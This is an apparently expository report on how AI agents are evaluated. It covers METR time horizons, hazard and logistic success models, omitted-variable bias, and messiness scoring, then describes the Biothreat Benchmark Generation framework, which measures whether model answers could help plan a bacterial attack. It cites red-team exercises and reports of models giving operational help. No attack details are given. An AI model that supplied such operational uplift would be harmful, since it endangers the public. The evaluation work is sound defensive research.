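The philosopher Toby Ord applied the chain argument to the length of AI agents' tasks. He used data from METR, which estimates each system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In the constant-hazard model that Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes, every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. An agent's chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

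$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This curve arises, for example, if each task consists of many equal subtasks that fail independently and must all succeed. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

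If the model holds, an evaluator can use it to estimate how much the omitted work would lower an agent's success rate. For example, a hypothetical agent with a two-hour half-life would pass half the time on a test that consists of writing a program that takes a person two hours to write. If installing the program for a customer would take a person another hour, the agent's chance of completing the whole job is $2^{-3/2}$, or about 35%.

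There are good reasons to doubt that the hazard is constant. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded on more than 20% of them. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, although Ord notes that combining people of different ability would also produce a slower decline.

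Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale $s$ sets the length of task a system can manage. If $k = 1$, the hazard is constant. If $k$ is smaller, the hazard falls as a task goes on, and if $k$ is larger, it rises. Hamilton found values of $k$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These results persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in February 2026.

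However, the Weibull curve fits METR's data no better than the logistic curve METR uses. Each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves nearly coincide around 50% success but diverge at high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. Neither curve is therefore a reliable way to predict how an omitted step affects a job that needs 99% reliability.

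A falling success curve also can't show how risk changes within a task. Ord raised this problem in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao (2026) works it out formally in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. If half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of four hours (again invented numbers), its average success rate is 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 15% on four-hour tasks. The average hazard appears to fall with length because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, even though each task's hazard is constant.

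Repeated runs of the same task provide evidence, which the curve can't, about whether equally long tasks differ in difficulty. If they do, an agent should tend to pass the same ones every time and fail the same others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in METR's data, a system's runs on a given task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. A statistical model in which runs are independent and success rates depend on task length predicted about 60%.

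Zhao estimated $k$ from how often two runs both succeed, and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the five leading models in METR's older data release, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. The analysis assumes, among other things, that runs are independent once the task is given and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. The data can't confirm either assumption. A rising hazard could come from compounding errors, or from difficulty that grows faster for agents than for people as tasks get longer. Distinguishing the two would require repeated runs on versions of the same task at several lengths.

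The constant-hazard formula remains a reasonable starting point for estimating omitted work when used near the 50% horizon. It is likely to underestimate success on long jobs if task difficulty varies widely, and to overestimate it if the omitted work is harder per minute than the tested work.

### Omitted-variable bias in comparisons across tasks

Evaluators often compare tasks within a suite to find out what makes them hard. If they study one feature and leave out another that varies with it, they attribute the effects of both to the one they studied. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

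Let $Y$ be the success rate on a task in per cent, $L$ the number of doublings in its length, and $M$ its messiness, a score for how far it resembles untidy real work. Assume that both length and messiness affect success, and that messiness varies with length:

$$Y = a + bL + cM + e, \qquad M = g + dL + u$$

The terms $e$ and $u$ are variation unrelated to length. Substituting for $M$ gives

$$Y = (a + cg) + (b + cd)L + (e + cu)$$

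An evaluator who compares success with length alone therefore estimates a slope of $b + cd$ instead of $b$. The bias, $cd$, is the effect of the omitted factor multiplied by its association with length.

For illustration, let each doubling of length reduce success by 6 percentage points if messiness stays the same, and let each point of messiness reduce it by 8. If messiness rises by half a point per doubling, the apparent effect of length is

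$$-6 + (-8 \times 0.5) = -10$$

Over four doublings, from 15 minutes to four hours, the evaluator would attribute a 40-point fall to length, when length accounts for 24 points.

The bias changes sign if designers make their longest tasks unusually tidy so that a program can grade them. If messiness falls by half a point per doubling, the apparent slope is $-6 + 4 = -2$, and length seems to have little effect. If messiness doesn't vary with length, the apparent slope is correct, though a suite of tidy tasks would still overstate success on messy ones.

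The slope of −10 is the right one for predicting success on new tasks in which length and messiness go together as they did in the suite. It also describes the full effect of lengthening a task if longer work becomes messier *because* it is longer, for instance because a customer has more time to change the requirements. Adjusting for messiness would then remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. The slope of −6 describes the effect of lengthening a task while keeping it equally messy.

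Hamilton raises the same concern about METR's data, where length and difficulty are so closely related that it is hard to tell which one a time horizon reflects. A straight line is only an approximation for success rates, since they can't go below zero. The formula doesn't hold exactly for a logistic curve, where leaving out a factor that affects success usually makes the slope too shallow, even if the factor is unrelated to length.

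### Level, ranking and trend

An omission can make a system's score wrong while leaving its position relative to other systems, or its rate of improvement, correct.

A ranking stays the same if the omitted factor reduces every system's success by the same proportion, but it can reverse if some systems cope better with that factor. Suppose system A passes 60% of a test and system B passes 50%, but A completes an omitted final step 50% of the time and B completes it 80% of the time. Their overall success rates are then 30% and 40%. B overtakes A because B's rate on the omitted step is 1.6 times A's, while A's rate on the test is only 1.2 times B's. An omitted factor also affected the two airline agents unequally, since they had similar scores but one gave in to customers four times as often as the other.

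The required reliability can also change a ranking. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula for converting a 50% horizon $h$ into the horizon at success rate $p$:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The slope $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls with task length. A hypothetical system with a 50% horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Another with a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so it is better for a customer who needs reliability, even though its 50% horizon, the usual measure, is shorter.

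For trends, the important point is whether the penalty from omitted factors stays constant. If the measured horizon doubles every $d$ months and omitted factors always divide it by $c$, real work reaches any milestone later by

$$\text{delay} = d \log_2 c$$

With a four-month doubling time, a fourfold penalty causes an eight-month delay but doesn't change the growth rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used this reasoning to argue that even a tenfold error in its horizons would move its forecasts by only about two years, given a doubling time of seven months. Epoch AI, a research institute, likewise emphasizes METR's doubling time more than the horizon. Its reasons are the narrow range of tasks, the reliability that real work requires, and the context that jobs such as answering email depend on.

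The delay can still be long. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. If horizons double every seven months and the gap stays that size, visual computer use would be about three to four years behind.

If the penalty changes as models improve, the measured trend is wrong too. A measured doubling time of four months means three doublings in a year. If the penalty shrinks from fourfold to twofold over that year because newer models cope better with the omitted factor, performance on real work doubles four times, or once every three months. If the penalty grows from fourfold to eightfold, performance on real work doubles only twice, or once every six months.

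An omission can distort a measured trend if its size relative to the task varies with task length. On a second dataset, the programming suite SWE-bench Verified, METR found a doubling time of under three months. It suspects this is partly because the estimates of human time left out the time people need to get to know the code. Suppose this takes an hour. Problems that need a further 15 minutes and four hours appear to differ in length by a factor of 16, or four doublings, but with the extra hour they differ by a factor of four, or two doublings. Leaving out the hour would make a model that progressed from the shorter problem to the longer one seem to have improved twice as fast.

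There is some evidence that messiness doesn't have a large effect of this kind. When METR split its tasks by messiness, it found similar but noisier trends, which is what a roughly constant penalty would produce. This evidence covers only the range of messiness and task length in METR's suite. When METR (2026) introduced a new suite, the long-run doubling time was the same, at 196 days, but comparing the two suites can't reveal errors caused by omissions they share.

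Recent changes in the trend are harder to interpret. For most of its longer tasks, METR had only estimates of how long people take, not timed attempts, and it acknowledges that systematic errors in these estimates could lead it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Equal growth in the horizon may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the relationship between length and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks.

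Omitting collaboration may matter more as time horizons grow. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. Leaving out collaboration therefore makes a three-month project much less realistic but hardly affects a ten-minute task, so the performance penalty from including it would probably grow with task length. METR has no data to estimate the size of that penalty because its suite has no tasks that involve several exchanges with a person.

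## Turning a vague factor into a scored variable

An evaluator who wants to adjust for an omitted factor needs a number for it. Factors such as untidiness usually start out as impressions, and two evaluators may mean different things by them. One way to get a number is to break the factor into features that are either present or absent and have people rate every task for each one. The evaluator then checks that the raters agree, decides whether to add the features up, and tests whether the result explains failures that task length doesn't. METR followed most of this procedure with its messiness score, a count from 0 to 16 of features that make a task resemble untidy real work, and tested the score against task length.

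### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and the other 66 were single steps of software work that take seconds. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in an hour and another in four counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

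Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. If a task gave partial scores, the researchers set a pass mark that represented human performance. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which $p$ is 50%), and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$, so a hypothetical agent with a one-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would pass about 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks.

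A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. It doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Task length leaves much of the variation in an AI agent's success unexplained. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page tracking results for new systems, describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent passed about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

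An evaluator can check whether different models do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks before looking for a feature that separates the easy tasks from the hard ones. Kwa and colleagues found that they do, with an average correlation of 0.38 between models after allowing for how long each task takes people. Some of that correlation may come from poor time estimates. If the people who attempted an easy task happened to be slow, every model would do better on it than its estimated length predicts.

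### Writing the definitions

Kwa and colleagues got the idea of messiness from reading failed runs. They noticed that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out information. In one security task, agents tried one file encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified the right one.

The researchers chose 16 features that they expected to make real tasks harder than the ones in the suite and to affect how well agents do. They wrote a definition for each so that a rater could answer yes or no. Seven of them are:

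| Feature | The rater answers yes if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task represents or comes from a real problem, and nobody has deliberately cut it down to something easier |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something the agent can't easily replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak performer with a background in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their possible score in the first half of the attempt |
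| Dynamic environment | The surroundings change in ways that matter to success, even if the agent does nothing |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with other agents or services as events happen, or run several live processes at once |
| No means of checking | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer partway through, and checking takes real work |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |

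The definitions are most useful where they settle borderline cases. Real-time coordination includes managing several training runs in parallel but not monitoring a single one. Hidden marking criteria count only if they leave the agent unsure what to do, so a question about the number of days in March doesn't qualify even if its criteria are hidden. Some definitions still require guesswork. To rate irreversible mistakes, for example, a rater has to imagine someone at the 20th percentile of people with the right background.

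None of the 16 messiness features covers familiarity with a particular project. Kwa and colleagues found that this mattered a great deal when they tested agents on problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half. Models failed all 30 attempts at this problem, yet a task like it could get a low messiness score.

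### Rating the tasks and checking agreement

Two METR contractors and one researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues don't report how often the raters agreed, which makes the score harder to trust or reproduce. The choice of rater may also matter. In another part of the paper, contractors graded solutions to the problems from METR's code, and their marks had a correlation of only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the code's maintainers. Rating a task's features is different from grading solutions, but it also depends on understanding the work.

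Agreement can look better than it is when a feature is rare. Suppose two raters each find a feature in five of 100 tasks, but never in the same task. They agree on the other 90 tasks. For yes-or-no questions, the Brennan–Prediger kappa is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of tasks on which the raters agree, so here it is 0.8. That score suggests strong agreement, even though the raters never agreed that the feature was present. METR's tasks had on average about three of the 16 features, so roughly 80% of the answers were "no". For such ratings, an evaluator should also report how often one rater's "yes" matches another's.

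It also helps to have raters try the definitions on a small batch of tasks, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definitions that caused them. Raters should not know how agents performed, because a rater who knows that every model failed a task may be tempted to call it messy.

### Adding features up or keeping them separate

Kwa and colleagues gave each task one point for every feature present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

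A simple sum treats every feature as equally important, so an opponent that exploits the agent's mistakes adds one point, and so does a marking scheme with hidden details. It also counts overlapping features twice. For instance, a task that requires an agent to improve itself will usually also require it to modify itself.

Estimating a separate effect for each feature would avoid these problems, but it requires more data than METR had. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin counts 46 families of similar tasks among the study's HCAST tasks, fewer than three per feature. With so little data, a sum is sensible, although it can't show which features hurt performance. A compromise would be to group related features in advance, for example those about feedback and those about irreversible mistakes, and estimate one effect for each group.

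### Testing whether the score explains failures

To test the score, Kwa and colleagues took each task's observed success rate and subtracted the rate they would expect from its length. They fitted a straight line to these differences against messiness, using only the HCAST tasks. The slope was −0.081, so each additional point of messiness went with a drop of about 8.1 percentage points in success rate, relative to the rate expected from length. The $R^2$ was 0.251, so messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

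The "8.1%" that Kwa and colleagues report probably means percentage points, because the caption of the relevant plot describes a plain difference. Elsewhere in the paper, they divide the difference by the predicted rate. If they had done that here, a point of messiness would lower a predicted success rate of 40% by only about three percentage points.

Fitting length first probably makes the slope too shallow. Messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, so the prediction from length already includes part of the effect of messiness (the omitted-variable bias described earlier). If the relationships are linear and the correlation between length and messiness is $\rho$, a true effect of $c$ appears as $c(1-\rho^2)$. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, a true effect of −0.108 would appear as −0.081. Fitting length and messiness together would avoid this.

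The choice of features biases the slope in the other direction. The researchers picked features that seemed to cause trouble for the models of the time, so they expect the score to correlate more strongly with failure than it should. They also expect adjustments based on the score to work less well for models released much earlier or later. An evaluator would therefore need to retest the 2025 slope before applying it to a current agent.

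A correlation across tasks also doesn't show that making a task messier would make an agent fail. Kwa and colleagues tested this directly by changing one task, in which the agent has to find a fact in a collection of documents. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and removed the relevant report's name from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the model o1 succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34%. With the original instructions, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

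The experiment covered only about a hundred runs. If half of them used each version, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the change made no difference. The design is still worth copying on more tasks, because comparing two versions of the same task rules out most other explanations.

Messiness had no clear effect on the rate of improvement. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner halves. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

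### Extending the line to real projects

Going from a messiness score of 3 to a score of 9, the low end for a research paper, adds six points. If the line held that far, success would fall by

$$6 \times 8.1 = 48.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

On a linear fit, an agent that passed 50% of its tasks at a score of 3 would pass 1.4% at a score of 9. An agent that passed 40% at a score of 3 would have a pass rate below zero at 9, so the relationship can't stay linear. Kwa and colleagues describe the line as only a rough approximation.

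A logistic curve with the same slope at 50% success keeps the result above zero. It gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.324 \times 6}} \approx 12.5\%$$

where 0.324 is 0.081 divided by 0.25, the steepness of the logistic function at that point. For two extra points of messiness, the line and the curve give almost the same answer, 33.8% and 34.3%. For six, one estimate is about nine times the other. No task in the suite scored above 8, so the data can't show which is closer to the truth.

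Real projects may not follow either curve. Features can make each other worse, as when an agent gets no feedback and can't undo its mistakes. Real projects also include help that the suite's tasks lack, such as colleagues who can answer questions. To find out how agents do on very messy work, an evaluator has to write tasks with messiness scores of 9 or more and pay people to grade them.

### Using a model to rate the tasks

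In 2026, an analyst with data and support from METR looked for features that make some tasks unexpectedly easy or hard for newer agents. The measure of difficulty was a residual (actual minus predicted success), averaged over four models:

$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\big(s_{m,i} - \hat p_m(t_i)\big)$$

Here $s_{m,i}$ is the success rate of model $m$ on task $i$, and $\hat p_m(t_i)$ is the rate the model's time-horizon curve predicts for a task of that length. A positive residual means the task was easier for the models than its length suggests. The four models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI.

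Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the tasks. The analyst placed it inside each task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it about 25 features, mostly through yes-or-no questions. The features included whether an agent could easily check its score, whether it could recover from any mistake, and whether the task required new ideas. The analyst refined the definitions on a small subset of tasks and named the three most promising features before running the full analysis.

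The result was mostly null. The three promising features had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction. In a wider set of features, only one had a significant effect in the expected direction: whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures of association.

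Testing many features makes a false discovery likely. With 25 independent features that have no effect and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or about 72%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.2% for each feature. The analyst corrected for the number of features but not for testing each one on three measures, so the single borderline result is weak evidence.

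A model can rate hundreds of tasks cheaply, but its ratings may be circular. GPT-5.4 had to judge whether an approach was "known", and it probably learned from much the same material as the models under test. Its ratings may therefore partly reflect whether a model can do the task, which is what the feature was supposed to explain. This risk is greatest for the one feature that reached significance. The few ratings the analyst checked by hand seemed reasonable, but some definitions were vague. If experts rated a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings, comparing the two sets would show which features a model can rate reliably.

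These results are compatible with the 2025 finding, because the analyst studied newer models and different features, and tested the features mainly one at a time or in small combinations. The suite may also be too uniform to show such effects, since nearly all its tasks are software tasks that a program can grade. If nearly every task has a feature, that feature can't explain why agents pass some tasks and fail others, even if it matters a great deal outside the suite.

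### The dispute over task realism

Witkin argues that METR should have treated results on the messiest half of its tasks as its main result. METR says its messiness features capture some of the ways real tasks differ from its own. By Witkin's reading of METR's chart, no model in the 2025 paper passed more than 30% of the messiest half. METR didn't comment on the article before publication, but it has addressed many of the same points elsewhere.

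METR largely accepts that its tasks are too tidy, and on its tracking page it describes them as much "cleaner" than economically valuable work. In a January 2026 note on limitations, METR says this is hard to fix because developers also train models on gradable tasks. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones developers use.

Witkin's preferred headline would still overstate success on something like a research paper, because even in the messiest half of the suite no task scores above 8 for messiness. The tasks in that half also tend to be longer, and the 30% figure doesn't separate the effects of length and messiness. A time horizon fitted only to the messier tasks would be a fairer comparison, although it would be imprecise with so few tasks. METR could meet much of the objection by reporting one next to the overall figure.

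Witkin also thinks the human times are inflated. METR found many of the people through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task. He points out that METR's own maintainers were far faster than contractors, and suggests that a five-hour task might take a specialist one hour. METR agrees that its times probably overestimate how long experts need, and recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The test on METR's own code supports this, since agents did about as well as contractors' times predicted and worse than maintainers' times predicted. A company estimating how much of an experienced engineer's work an agent could take over should therefore assume a shorter horizon than the published one.

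The two sides disagree more about the trend. Witkin thinks specialists would save the most time on long tasks, so horizons have grown more slowly than METR reports. METR replies that its tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, which makes errors of this kind fairly unimportant. If specialists took as long as METR's participants on the shortest tasks but only a quarter as long on the longest, the range would shrink from 10,000 to 2,500, or from 13.3 doublings to 11.3. A doubling time of seven months would then become just over eight. The effect on recent growth could be larger, because recent growth covers fewer doublings.

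Some of Witkin's own evidence points the other way. He quotes METR's finding that people spent 25–75% of their time on some short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that time would make the short tasks shorter, which would widen the range of task lengths and reduce the doubling time. METR would need specialists' times for both short and long tasks to settle the question.

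METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which offers some support for the trend. But these were benchmarks too, so they probably leave out many of the same factors, and many of the horizons were extrapolated beyond the lengths of the tasks.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the 50% success rate shows nothing about reliable performance. METR acknowledges in its note that some work is worth automating only if an agent succeeds more than 98% of the time. It estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, whereas the whole 2025 suite had 170 tasks.

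### Where horizons stand now

The scores in the 2025 paper are out of date. Its best model, o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. By then METR had moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, but the best models could already do some of its hardest tasks. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

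In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

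Critics still doubt that these figures carry over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply much shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's chart do. He calculates that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement, which earlier versions of the suite had mostly left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

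## Adding operational steps to a question set: the biothreat case

METR's messiness score describes tasks that a suite already contains. If no task requires a factor, evaluators have to write new tasks that do. The fullest public attempt to do this for operational factors is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which three papers introduced in December 2025. It is meant to measure whether a language model's answers could help someone plan and carry out an attack with bacteria. The framework comes from Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design, the company whose expert exercises Shoemaker described. Shoemaker is also a co-author. The public versions omit the full task list and most details of the later stages to avoid helping an attacker.

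### What earlier question sets left out

Earlier tests concentrated on scientific knowledge. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* (2024) prioritised access to information because AI systems at the time were mainly good at synthesising existing text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's description of tests that cover five stages, from ideation to release. Operational security, or avoiding discovery, is not one of those stages.

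High scores on knowledge tests haven't always meant that a model was useful to an attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out that GPT-4 correctly answered 60–75% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, while earlier studies of a range of models found no significant uplift over using the internet alone. Those models are now old, but the format is still a problem because an attacker doesn't get a list of answers to choose from.

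*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of existing question sets. First, the questions are a loose collection that doesn't capture the parts of a threat or the links between them. Second, the sets don't allow for attackers of different ability, although an answer that helps a novice may be useless to a state weapons programme. Third, they neglect work that isn't strictly biological but affects the biology. For example, different production methods require different security measures. The team says models gave a lot of operational help in several cases in its earlier experiments, but outsiders can't check this because non-disclosure and security restrictions prevent the team from describing those cases.

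The first criticism includes an example of what a total score hides. Two models answer 100 questions, divided into ten groups of ten that each measure a different aspect of risk. Model 1 gets 40 right and Model 2 gets 50, so Model 2 looks more dangerous. But Model 1 gets four right in every group, while Model 2 gets all ten right in five groups and none in the other five.

The same problem arises if the groups are steps in a task. Suppose an attacker needs the answer to one randomly chosen question at each of the ten steps. Model 1 answers all ten correctly with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, and Model 2 never does. But an attacker who can already manage the five steps on which Model 2 fails needs only the other five answers. Model 1 gets those right about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$), and Model 2 always does. Neither model's total is enough to tell which is more dangerous, because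 that depends on what the attacker already knows.

### Building the list of tasks

The team drafted an outline of a bacterial attack, and ten biosecurity experts with technical and operational backgrounds reviewed it. The final version has nine categories, divided into 27 elements. Ackerman and colleagues call it a schema because "chain" would suggest a fixed sequence, but the real process has feedback loops and alternative routes. For the same reason, an evaluator can't multiply scores for the nine categories to estimate an attacker's chance of success.

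Three of the categories cover decisions about the weapon, the target and the agent. The team included them because access to a model might make a group more confident of success, and so more likely to try. These three categories contain 405 of the final 1,361 questions, about 30%.

The same ten experts then listed the tasks in each element, which came to 117 after the team merged duplicates. They marked each task as technical, operational or both, and as essential or merely helpful. They also noted whether it applied to every route and roughly estimated how much AI could help. The distinction between essential and helpful tasks matters because an attacker who fails at a helpful task can still succeed. The technical and operational labels would let evaluators directly compare a model's answers on the two kinds of work, but Ackerman and colleagues do not publish the number of tasks with each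 label or any results by label.

Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote questions that an attacker might ask while doing each task. The second group was meant to imitate attackers without technical expertise. At least three people worked on every task, and five worked on those where AI might help extensively. The researchers reduced the resulting 2,991 questions to 1,361 by removing those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merging equivalent questions, and setting aside some that were too specific.

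They also removed many operational questions that apply to terrorism in general, reserving them for possible use in other suites. They did this to keep the schema specific to biological weapons and to avoid measuring the same thing twice. But an attacker still has to deal with those general problems, so a developer who runs only the biological suite would still omit some of the operational factors that the framework was meant to add. The paper doesn't report how many questions were removed for this reason.

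### Selecting prompts that search can't answer

The next step was to turn the questions into prompts, the exact wording given to a model. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected over 7,000 candidates from a website where people wrote prompts, red-team exercises, and existing question sets. The team planned the exercises so that participants with different technical and operational skills would play attackers in detailed scenarios. After removing duplicates, checking quality and testing whether each prompt could reveal uplift, the team kept 1,010.

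The team tested for uplift by checking whether ordinary search tools could easily answer the prompt. They kept a prompt for at least one of four reasons: the information might not be on the web, the problem was too complex for simple searches, finding everything would take a long time, or search gave a wrong answer. A good answer from a model is then evidence that the model offers something a search engine doesn't.

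This is much cheaper than a trial that compares people with and without the model, but it provides weaker evidence. A group planning an attack might have months, textbooks and a trained member, so a question that a quick search can't answer might not delay the group for long. A prompt might also pass the check because the person checking it searched badly.

Because the filter removes every question that search can answer, the suite deliberately omits some of what an attacker needs to know. A model's score on the remaining prompts shows where it might add information, but not how much of the whole process a person could complete with its help. The original 1,361 questions would be better for measuring that, although they too exclude information that was easy to find or common to all terrorism.

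### The pilot

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the prompts on one unnamed model and analysed 942 responses. Fifteen experts rated the responses. Some had PhD-level training in microbiology or a related science, while others specialised in biosecurity or in the covert operations of terrorists and states. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 responses, which implies three to six ratings per response.

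The experts rated accuracy, completeness and hazard from 0 to 10. They also rated how novel the response was and how likely a user would be to accept it. The paper labels the hazard rating "safety", although a higher number means a more dangerous response. The two thresholds for concern were ratings of 6 and 8.

| Rating | Mean out of 10 | At or above 6 | At or above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
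| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

On the experts' scale, a completeness score of 4 means that a response has some of the relevant steps but probably not enough detail to carry out the task. The typical response was therefore mostly accurate but probably too incomplete to use. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk.

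An evaluator who scored only accuracy, as knowledge tests usually do, would have flagged almost nine in ten responses, while requiring all three ratings to reach 6 flagged one in ten.

The team's method of combining the experts' ratings may not suit operational questions. The team took the median rating for each response, discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and calculated a new median. Suppose two microbiologists rate the accuracy of an answer about secrecy at 7 and 8, and a specialist in covert operations rates it at 3. The median is 7, so the specialist's rating is discarded and the new median is 7.5. This could happen because the rating tools assigned responses to experts at random. The team found that discarding ratings moved medians by less than 2% overall, but the change could have been larger in a small category. Reporting how often specialists and non-specialists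 disagreed would show whether this was a problem.

The pilot also has a combined risk score, which shows how hard a multi-part measure can be to check. With $H$, $A$ and $C$ for hazard, accuracy and completeness, $p$ for a penalty if users are unlikely to accept the response, and $b$ for a novelty bonus, the printed formula is

$$\text{risk} = (1-p)(1+b)\times 5H \times \frac{AC}{2}$$

with a further weight for refusals. Before the penalty, bonus and weight, the mean ratings give about $17.2 \times 17.4 = 298$. The paper reports an average of 32.81 and sets its thresholds at 55 and 70. Adding the two terms instead of multiplying them gives 34.5, and a maximum of 100. The printed formula therefore probably has a multiplication sign where there should be a plus.

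Open-ended prompts are expensive mainly because experts have to rate the answers. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in preliminary checks that an automated grader matched experts in applying a scoring rubric. But their work covered biological knowledge and laboratory protocols, so someone would have to repeat the check on operational answers, which may depend more on circumstances and have no published protocol to compare with.

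### Does the operational result hold up?

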